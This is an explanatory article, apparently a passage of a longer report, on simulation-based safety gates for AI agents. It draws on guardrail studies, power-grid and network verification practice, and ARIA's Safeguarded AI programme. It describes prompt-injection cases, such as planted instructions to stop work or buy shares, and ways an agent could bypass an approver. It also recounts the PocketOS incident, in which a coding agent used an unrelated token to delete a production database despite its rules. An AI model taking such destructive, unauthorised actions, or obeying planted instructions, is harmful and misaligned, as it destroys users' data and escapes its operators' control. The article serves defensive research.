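- the agent's most recent steps, up to seven in the tests
- a list of written policies, which a language model has extracted from safety documents

The model makes two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen. The long-term prediction covers whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle that may be irreversible, or leads away from what the user asked for. The model doesn't describe each later screen, because Chen and colleagues consider such forecasts unreliable when the environment can change at any time.

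The model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the action doesn't run. The agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which SafePred checks in the same way.

One policy requires every action to serve the user's goal, so the safe set roughly reflects what the user wants. In one case, a user had asked an agent to indent some lines of code, and the screen showed a planted instruction to stop working. The agent was about to stop, but SafePred gave that action a risk score of 0.8 and produced advice to ignore the instruction and indent the lines.

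### SafePred's results on delayed harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, as the predictor. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions. They compared SafePred with other systems, including HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies but makes no predictions.

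| Guardrail | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These are large gains, but most of the improvement in safety came from resisting planted instructions, which are an immediate danger. There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carried a long-term risk, and the agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a guardrail. With SafePred, it followed them in all 44. It also did so with a simple safety prompt, but then it completed only one of the tasks.

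The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks as 35.0%, the same as its rate on all 100 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that rate. The paper's other figures imply 11 completed tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations, so SafePred might do better on tasks with more delayed harm to prevent. SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and tripled the running time.

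### SeerGuard on phones

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar check for agents that operate phones. The check first rejects openly malicious requests. This step catches little by itself, because in 136 of the 150 dangerous tasks in the main test, the request looked harmless and the danger arose only on the phone.

SeerGuard therefore also checks each action. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, receives a screenshot and the proposed tap, describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. Describing the screen takes less computation than drawing it, and a safety check depends on whether a payment will go through, not on how the confirmation page will look.

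In one case, a post in a note-sharing app contained a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. Before safety training, the model labeled the next step, opening a stock-trading app, as safe, but after training it predicted a possible financial loss and blocked the step.

The trained model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people, 73% for GPT-5.1, and about 50% for guessing.

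Yu and colleagues report their main results as weighted scores that combine several outcomes. The rates below, without and with SeerGuard, are approximate and were calculated from those scores.

| Agent | Dangerous tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
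| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous completions, but with it the agents refused roughly a fifth of the harmless tasks. Few people would keep using a phone assistant that refused so often. Some of these refusals probably occur because SeerGuard ends the task after blocking an action, whereas SafePred prompts the agent for another one.

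### A guardrail that takes over

Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for instance when an agent is steering a car toward an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues apply runtime assurance to language models. Their guardrail, ReGuard, combines a monitor with a fallback that supplies a safer action. A small language model learns both tasks by trial and error in a simulator that produces outcomes such as collisions.

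The monitor estimates how close the system will come to failure if the fallback does its best from now on:

V(x) = max over fallback strategies of (min over future time of the distance to failure)

If V(x) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. ReGuard lets the agent act if its estimate for the proposed action is positive; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

One of their shopping tests shows why this differs from checking the next state. A cart holds seven items costing $469.89 in total. The agent can remove five of them before checkout, and the final total must not exceed $50. An agent based on a small Llama model removed items in this order:

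| Item removed | Cart total afterward | Cheapest final total still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made failure unavoidable, because the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. But every removal lowered the total, so a check that only compared the cart before and after each removal would have approved all five. ReGuard finished the same task with a cart of $40.94.

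ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, which had no special training. In the more informative driving tests, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 44% for a similar model trained on a language model's judgments of single actions and 85% for a guardrail with direct access to the car's true position.

Pandya and colleagues also paired a good fallback with a monitor that detected only imminent collisions. The success rate barely improved because the monitor triggered the fallback too late.

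ReGuard's monitor also wrongly approved 44% of the driving actions from which its fallback then failed to recover. The monitor has to be trained in a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, for one fixed definition of failure. Someone would have to build that simulator before training the monitor for a website that nobody can copy.

### No prediction, advice or veto

SafePred's developers tested their own product. Zhao and colleagues tested the general approach by comparing agents that received no predictions, agents that received predictions as optional advice, and agents whose actions could be blocked based on predictions. Their predictor follows SafePred's design, and in the main tests the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

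The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The safety score falls when an agent breaks rules about tools, files or the flow of information. The completion score includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
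| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

In office work, the veto improved the safety score of all four models. Qwen gained 8.3 points and lost only 1.2 in task completion, while GLM gained 10.1 and lost 8.4. These results are better than the paper's title, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, might suggest.

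Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The paper's three baselines for Qwen without prediction have safety scores ranging from 76.8 to 78.8, so Gemini's 2.7-point gain from the veto could be mostly chance.

Advice from each of three different predictors lowered Qwen's safety score, by between 3.4 and 5.9 points, and that consistency makes the result harder to dismiss. Based on the recorded reasoning, one possible explanation is that agents sometimes treat a low risk score as permission to go ahead. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it. The predictor found no private data in the report and returned a risk of zero, so the agent filed it. The benchmark then recorded a violation of a different rule, about access to a neighboring case.

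On simulated household tasks, the veto was less useful. The share of runs that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but GLM's fell from 28% to 21%. The other two models' shares fell by less than two percentage points.

The veto also used more tokens. On office tasks it used about 850,000 per task, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without prediction, and on household tasks it used 3.2 times as many. The increase occurs because each check includes the history and policies again, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another check.

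### Predicting further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors separately, using recordings of earlier runs. They gave seven models the situation at one step and asked whether a particular action would break a rule. On office tasks, the action was either the one the agent was about to take or one up to five steps later.

The models' accuracy often stayed fairly high as they predicted further ahead, but several models' recall, the share of risky actions they flagged, dropped sharply after the first step. Accuracy can stay high despite this drop because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is 95% accurate but flags none of the risky ones.

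Errors also build up when each prediction depends on the one before. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right only 53% of the time.

But this test is harder than a gate's task. The predictor also has to guess what the agent will do next, and the scoring compares its answer with one exact step of the recording. Suppose a model correctly predicts that an agent will publish private data, but places the event two steps too early. The scoring counts this as a false alarm and a missed risk, even though a gate could have used the warning.

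An earlier study, *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), also found that models did better over short horizons than long ones. It tested three models that are now well out of date. Given a screen and an action, the models chose the correct next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to write out the whole procedure for a task, 50% to 65% of their plans matched the software's documentation.

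When the same models could read the relevant tutorial page, their plans matched in 85% to 95% of cases. Much of the problem was apparently that the models didn't know how the particular software worked, which a developer can fix by supplying the manual.

### What happens when the predictions are wrong or irrelevant

If a predictive gate improves safety because of what it predicts, corrupting the predictions should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the veto, and they also replaced the predictions with results from a sandbox. These are Qwen's scores on the office tasks:

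| Feedback from the check | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the irrelevant version, the agent might read "This workspace contains several folders and documents" when it needed to know that its draft contained private data. Safety rose slightly, but task completion fell by more than 10 points.

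Zhao and colleagues replaced only the explanation and kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block dangerous actions. They take the result as a sign that safety gains don't depend on meaningful predictions, but it shows that the veto works without a useful explanation, while the agent needs one to find an acceptable alternative. Gemini even became somewhat less safe when its explanations were irrelevant.

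The inverted version also changed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions the predictor classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. The safety score was the highest in the table because the agent got almost nothing done and so broke few rules. Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 this way with a completion score of 4.7, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

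### Why safe steps can make an unsafe sequence

Even when Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and checked the actual result, Qwen's office tasks still contained violations. The sandbox showed what one action did, and the gate applied the safety checks available for that action. A sequence of actions can be unsafe in several ways even if each step passes such a test.

Whether an action is harmful can depend on earlier actions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine. The link exposes confidential data only because of where the file came from, which a check of the folder alone can't detect. The gate needs to include this history in its state estimate, for instance with labels like FLOWSH's.

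A step can also lead to a dead end, as the third removal from the shopping cart did. The cart was still in an acceptable state, but no acceptable ending remained. To avoid dead ends, a gate can use a smaller safe set, S*, much like the recovery region in the simplex architecture:

x is in S* only if x is in S and some action a gives f(x, a) ∈ S*

The definition refers to itself because each later state must also have a safe continuation. A computer can check every possible sequence for a cart with seven items, but the gate for an agent on the open web would need good predictions many steps ahead, which is where language models are weakest.

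Small error rates also add up over many steps. If a gate has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe action at each of 30 risky steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such approval is 26%.

A gate can also block an action and later allow it even though the danger hasn't changed. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug that stood next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again with the strip still on, the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

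### Agents that don't consult the simulator or misread it

Even a perfect prediction doesn't help an agent that never requests it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents an exact copy of the environment in which they could try any action. The tasks included crossing a grid without falling, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in a puzzle. Because the simulator was always right, any failure to benefit must have come from how the agent used it.

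With the simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, by up to 8 percentage points. It was unchanged for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The smallest Qwen model used the simulator in 7% of runs and GPT-5 in 21%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every run and had the largest drop in success, from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues told agents to simulate before every action, results were even worse.

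Agents often planned repeatedly without making progress, or misinterpreted the simulator's output. Runs with more simulator calls tended to be less successful, although this may be partly because agents made more calls on hard tasks. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a choice they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several options and compare the results.

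These experiments measured task success, not safety, and all nine models are now old. The more recent models that Zhao and colleagues tested also seldom requested predictions, unlike the Claude agents that checked the meters in Xia's power-grid experiment. Xia's agents handled one kind of request and had an obvious reason to check it, whereas an office task contains many steps that need no simulation.

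A compulsory gate ensures that the check happens, but an agent whose action is blocked still has to understand why and find a better action.

### Why observed effects helped CAPER more

Zhao and colleagues found that running actions in a sandbox did no better than prediction on safety for Qwen and GLM. For Gemini, it raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved task completion. CAPER's approver blocked far fewer safe commands when it received observed effects instead of predicted ones.

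The two results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways. CAPER's test hid the harm inside a tool, whereas in many office tasks the agent can already see the relevant facts. For example, an agent about to publish a draft can read the private names in it, so it would learn little from a trial run.

The decisions also differ. CAPER's approver had to catch one planted harm per task, while the office benchmark deducts points for many kinds of violation over a whole workflow. Testing a single action may not reveal some of these violations.

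When prediction did prevent harm, it often reduced useful work too. SeerGuard refused harmless tasks, much as CAPER's approver blocked safe commands when it relied on predictions. The veto in Zhao's office tasks lowered task completion for three of the four models.

### The case for better predictors

Supporters of prediction can reply that Zhao and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose language models, and that models trained to predict consequences may do better. The study's results offer some support for this. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to simulate the environments that agents work in, kept fairly stable recall at longer horizons when it judged the later step directly.

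DreamGuard goes further in this direction by calculating risk without writing out what will happen. A small neural network keeps a numerical summary of the agent's steps so far, updates it for each proposed action, and calculates both the risk that the action is dangerous now and the risk that the run is heading toward danger. To train the network to predict the second risk, Lin and colleagues labeled the steps before a harmful action as partly risky, with higher values for steps closer to the harmful action.

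DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds per check, while SeerGuard takes about 1.7 seconds. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the unsafe long runs. In a live test with agents, its safety rate was 73% and its task utility was 90%, the best combination among the guardrails Lin and colleagues compared.

This answers the objections about cost and, partly, those about long horizons. But an agent can't tell from a risk score what would go wrong, and the experiment with irrelevant explanations suggests that agents finish fewer tasks without that information. DreamGuard also learns from labeled examples of harm, so it may miss dangers unlike those in its training data.

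Supporters can also argue that when nobody can copy the website, prediction should be compared with the realistic alternatives rather than with a sandbox. Those alternatives are a check that makes no prediction, a person who approves each step, or no gate. Chen and colleagues made one such comparison when they had several guardrails label recorded steps from the WASP web tasks as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A general safety classifier from OpenAI scored 89.4% and raised fewer false alarms than either. Prediction therefore added only about one percentage point to accuracy. SafePred's much larger gains in live runs may come mainly from the explanations and revised plans it gives the agent after a block.

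## Which parts of grid practice carry over to AI agents?

Grid operators' habits carry over to AI agents better than their calculations do. Without power-flow equations, a gate that checks an agent's actions can still test whether the system would survive a further failure, treat a simulation that returns no answer as a warning, and leave the decision to someone other than the agent. But each habit depends on conditions that many agents' tasks don't meet.

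### How the two domains differ

On the grid, a wrong reading usually stands out because it doesn't fit the others. A gate for a software agent often has better data, because it can read a file exactly. But whether an action is safe may depend on facts that no file contains, such as that an accountant still uses an old folder. Labels can also be wrong, such as "test" on a production database. Other data doesn't have to agree with that label, so no calculation will expose the mistake.

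The same power-flow equations apply to every grid, and only the data change. Software has no such common equations, since each service has its own rules for what "delete" does, and its owner can change them in the next update. A gate can run a copy of the software instead, if it can get one, but it can't copy people or markets. No equation predicts how a customer will react to an email, and the gate can't test one email on the customer and then reset them to test another.

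A line rated at 80 megawatts is overloaded at 90, no matter who asked for the power. But deleting a folder is harmless if its owner wants it gone and may be a disaster if not, even though the files left afterward are the same in both cases.

Grid operators can list thousands of contingencies because a grid consists of known equipment, and failure usually means that a piece of it disconnects. Even so, Spain's blackout showed that the list can leave out an important event. An agent's list would be much harder to write because a single service can fail in several ways, and people make mistakes too. For example, a payment service can refuse a payment, take it twice or report the wrong balance, and a colleague can misread a report.

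Enforcement differs too. A reliability coordinator is a separate organization with the authority to refuse an outage, whereas the person who runs an AI agent usually chooses the gate, puts up with its delays and can switch it off. The agent may also have several ways to take the same action, such as a built-in tool, a shell command or a direct request to a web service, so a gate on only one of them may not stop it.

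### Predicting the agent and the people around it

A contingency study calculates how the grid will respond when a line opens. Over the period the study covers, that response depends on physics and automatic equipment, so the study doesn't have to predict what the operator will do. Similarly, a gate that simulates only one step ahead doesn't have to predict the agent's next action, because it already has the agent's proposed command.

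Looking further ahead is harder, since later states depend on the agent's next actions and often on other people's. Suppose an agent emails a supplier about canceling an order. The supplier might cancel immediately, quote a fee or ask a question, and the agent then has to respond. If each round has five plausible replies and five plausible responses to each, there are 25 possible continuations after one round and 15,625 after three. Checking 9,000 contingencies on a grid takes 9,000 calculations, but they don't branch like this.

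A gate could run a copy of the agent to see what it would do next, but the copy would be reacting to simulated people. The copy may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is in a simulation, which would make the simulation less informative.

It is often better for the gate to check whether any action still open to the agent could cause serious harm than to predict what the agent will do. An agent that has no way to pay can't buy anything, whatever it decides to do. Checking permissions rules out some useful work, but it is much easier to get right than forecasting behavior.

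### Computer networks as a halfway case

Computer networks fall between a power grid and an agent's open-ended work. Like a grid, a network consists of known equipment, and engineers can state many of its requirements exactly, for example that customers can reach the web server but not the payroll database. But the equipment runs software, and manufacturers write and change its rules without always documenting them.

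Routers forward packets of data according to tables. They build these tables by exchanging messages with each other and following their configuration files, so a change to one file can alter the tables of routers that nobody touched. Batfish, a publicly available tool, predicts the effect before engineers apply the change:

1. It translates every router's configuration file into a common format.
2. It simulates the exchange of messages until the tables stop changing.
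3. It checks the tables against a requirement for all possible packets, not just a few test packets.
4. If the requirement fails, it gives an example of a packet that would go wrong and shows which rules were responsible.

In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, Fogel, Fung and colleagues describe an error based on a real university network. A customer connects through two routers, and one router's list of accepted addresses omits a block that the customer owns. Traffic for that block still arrives through the other router, so everything appears to work. If that router fails, the customer loses the connection to those addresses.

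Batfish detects this with a check called failure consistency, which resembles an N-1 test. Fogel and colleagues ran it and two other checks on two large university networks and found many violations of each. The networks' operators confirmed that most were errors and fixed several within a day.

Batfish can also show that a planned change is incomplete. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who expected to update two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider. Repeated tests showed that ten needed changes. Batfish is fast enough for this kind of repeated testing. On a laptop, it analyzed a network of 2,735 devices and answered 100 questions about it in about five minutes.

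### Where the network model was wrong

Brown and colleagues, who developed Batfish, found that most of its modeling errors came from undocumented router behavior. For example, an engineer may tell a router to filter a neighbor's messages using a rule that doesn't exist. The manual may not specify whether the router then accepts every message or none, so Batfish's developers have to find out by experiment.

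Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) had much worse results at Google. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, they report giving Batfish 1,500 configuration files from Google's network. It couldn't process any of them because the files used features it didn't support.

Batfish also gave a wrong answer about a test network of just three routers in a row. One configuration file set a connection's address before a command that, in Batfish's model, had to come first. Batfish ignored the address and reported that the middle router couldn't reach one of its neighbors. The manufacturer's software accepted the file, and the packets got through.

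That mistake would have caused a false block. But a tool that ignores a line it can't interpret could just as easily approve something unsafe, for example if that line stops customers from reaching a database.

Google's experience may not be typical. Its network is unusually large and combines several manufacturers' equipment. Brown and colleagues report that many large companies use Batfish. Krentsel and colleagues were also arguing for a different method. But they also surveyed 30 network engineers from various organizations, and 74% of those familiar with such tools named missing features as one of the biggest barriers to using them.

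### Running the real router software on a copy

Krentsel and colleagues prefer emulation, which runs the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary computers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) describe an emulator of this kind that Microsoft built in *CrystalNet*. They warn that in a network as large and varied as Microsoft's, even a small problem can quickly cause a large outage.

A 2019 talk at NANOG, a meeting of network operators, described how Microsoft used an emulated copy of about 5,000 routers. Several teams had to migrate more than 30 regions. Engineers could rehearse the whole procedure step by step on the copy, reset the copy to try another approach, and use it to train their colleagues.

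An emulator can reveal faults that Batfish's model can't represent. In one case at Google, a router sent an unusual but valid message that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's router and caused a partial outage. Batfish uses one idealized version of each protocol for every manufacturer, so neither router would misbehave in its simulation. An emulator that ran both routers' software could reproduce the crash.

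Emulation still misses faults in the physical hardware. Krentsel and colleagues describe a router whose chip didn't store the forwarding rules it should have. They also note that some results depend on which message arrives first, so a single run may not show a problem.

Testing further failures is slow as well. On a copy of 30 Google routers, each new configuration took about three minutes to settle. At that speed, testing the loss of each of 1,000 links one after another would take 50 hours, and testing every pair would take nearly three years. Running the tests in parallel on many computers would shorten this, but a model like Batfish is much better suited to searching through failures.

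Modeling and emulation can support each other. Brown and colleagues build small emulated networks with unusual configurations and check every day that Batfish gives the same results. Developers of AI gates could similarly use a fast model to search many possible failures and a sandbox to confirm the important ones.

### Testing the next failure

The N-1 test carries over well to agents that manage computer systems. Suppose a company keeps three copies of the database behind its website, and an agent proposes deleting two of them to save money. The website would still work, so a gate that tests only the resulting state would allow the deletion. An N-1 gate would block it, because the company would lose the data if the disk holding the last copy failed.

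The same test could stop an agent from removing a backup network connection or revoking the only other administrator's password. It works if someone can list the failures that matter and state what must still work after each one. Even an incomplete list of three failures, such as losing a disk, a data center or a password, would catch some actions that look harmless today.

The idea is of little use for an email to a customer. Nobody can list all the ways a reader might misunderstand a message, and there is often no spare component whose loss the gate could simulate.

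### When the simulation gives no answer

Grid operators treat a contingency that their simulation can't solve as a possible collapse. An agent's gate should likewise hold a command and refer it to a person if a test times out or the gate can't determine what a program does.

Blocking an action whenever the gate gives no answer works only if missing answers are rare. At Google, this rule would have blocked all 1,500 configuration files, and engineers would soon have switched the gate off. Developers therefore need to measure how often a gate fails to produce an answer on ordinary work before making it compulsory. Someone also has to be available to investigate missing answers, as an engineer is in a grid control room.

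Partial answers are easier to overlook. When Krentsel and colleagues simplified some of Google's files to 62 to 82 lines, Batfish failed to recognize 38 to 42 lines in each. Some of those lines controlled lights and fans, but others affected how the routers handled traffic. A gate should report what it left out, and treat the result as missing if the omitted part could affect safety.

Batfish handles a related problem well. In some networks, the routers keep switching between paths and never settle. Batfish reports this instead of forcing the simulation to produce a final routing table.

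Holding a command for simulation isn't always safe, because the agent may be responding to an emergency. For those cases, someone should prepare and test a fallback in advance, as UCTE recommended after the 2006 disturbance.

### Who holds the veto

An agent shouldn't approve its own actions, and in some cases neither should the person who set its task. That person wants the job done, but someone else may be harmed. The owner of the database or service that the agent would change is often in a better position to refuse.

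A separate approver helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Brown and colleagues found that companies keep scanning the live network even when they test changes beforehand, because people often make changes outside the official process. An AI agent will probably be able to do the same unless the approver controls the agent's passwords and access tokens. The approver also needs its own evidence, to avoid the shared-evidence failure that Xia describes.

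One approver might not have all the necessary information. The company hosting a database can see that the database is in use and has no recent backup, but it can't tell whether the user wants it deleted. A gate on the user's side can read the conversation but may not have access to the host's records. It makes sense to require approval from both for high-stakes actions.

An agent's tool call is fully specified before it runs, which gives agents an advantage over many human engineers. The approver can test exactly what will run and limit the approval to that call, for as long as the tested state holds. Brown and colleagues note that in companies that configure routers by hand, the exact change may not exist until an engineer logs in and types it. A reviewer can then examine only a rough plan.

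### Proving that a system is safe

The most ambitious proposal for gating AI comes from Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want an AI system to come with a mathematical guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't

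Here the world model can be any mathematical description of the environment, not just a language model. The proposal extends Rafy's guarantee, that a released command keeps the grid in the safe set, to all future effects of the AI system that matter to the specification. It also shares that guarantee's weakness, which is that no proof about a model can show that the model is right. Someone has to check that by comparing the model with the world. In Spain, even a perfect proof that the grid was safe if every generator obeyed the rules would not have prevented the blackout.

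Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. How detailed the model must be depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Where possible, the model should also be conservative, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. The guarantee can cover a set of models, so developers don't have to choose one and hope it is correct.

In the three-line example, with one line open and each line rated at 80 megawatts, the grid can survive another failure if the total transfer is at most 80. If the true transfer could be 20% above the estimate, a conservative verifier would allow an estimated transfer of at most 67 megawatts. If the true ratings could also be 20% lower than recorded, the limit would fall to 53. The guarantee would then hold despite both errors, but the gate would block much more maintenance.

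This answer works well when engineers can put believable bounds on their uncertainty, but it helps much less when the uncertainty is about people. A model that allows for anything the recipient of an email might do would include some disastrous responses, so the verifier could never approve the email. If the modelers exclude those responses, the guarantee again depends on their judgment. Even a perfect model wouldn't settle what the user intends, which belongs in the specification.

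### The Safeguarded AI program in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, has been developing these ideas in its Safeguarded AI program since 2024. ARIA set out to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

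In November 2025, the program canceled a planned phase for training specialized AI, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose models had improved so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that, as of May 2026, the program considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so it now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has moved £18 million from the canceled phase into tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

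Software is a sensible place to start because code already describes exactly what a program should do, so the gap between model and reality is smaller than for a power plant or a person. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, to protect internet connections to power grids and water systems. Energy-grid balancing is still listed as a possible later application.

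Ammann also accepts that as AI takes over more of the proving, people have to examine the specifications and assumptions more carefully. The program is paying for tools to help them. The program also plans to monitor systems while they run, to check whether new observations still fit the model. Monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption behind the proof, but it prevents harm only if there is still time to act, and Spain's cascade took 27 seconds.

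### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), and Railway, the company hosting the database, gives its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

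The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing software. When a login failed because of mismatched credentials, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send the deletion request straight to Railway. The volume held production data and its backups, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings had disappeared.

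More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data, though it later did so from its own systems. A simulation gate could have failed at any of its four parts.

**State estimate.** The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable evidence of what caused it, but a gate that relied on the same guess would have approved the request. To avoid that, the gate would have had to query Railway to find out which environment used the volume.

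**Transition model.** Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while its API, the interface that programs use, deleted them immediately. A gate relying on the dashboard's behavior would have wrongly predicted that the deletion was reversible. Railway documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a gate using this information would have predicted the danger. A sandbox with no network could have shown that the agent was trying to contact Railway, but not what Railway would do.

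**Safe set.** A rule against deleting production data unless a recent backup exists somewhere else would have been enough, and applying it doesn't require knowing what the user intended. A routine N-1 test could have revealed the problem before the agent did anything, because PocketOS had no recent backup it could restore if that volume failed.

**Enforcement.** According to Crane, PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's instructions both warned the agent against destructive actions, but instructions can't block a request. A gate in Railway's dashboard wouldn't have caught the request either, because the agent called the API directly. A gate on the agent's shell commands could have caught it. So could a gate in the API, which would also have covered requests from other programs.

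A gate would therefore have prevented the deletion if it had looked up the volume, simulated the API's real behavior and controlled the agent's access. But a more limited token would have prevented it without a simulation. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and a token restricted to that job couldn't have deleted the volume. Crane says Railway didn't offer such restrictions. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one project did exist, but admits that the token creation process didn't make this choice clear. A project token might still have allowed the deletion if staging and production belonged to the same project.

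Railway has since changed its API to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours as well. This helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, which is reasonable to expect for a database that customers use every day. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion.
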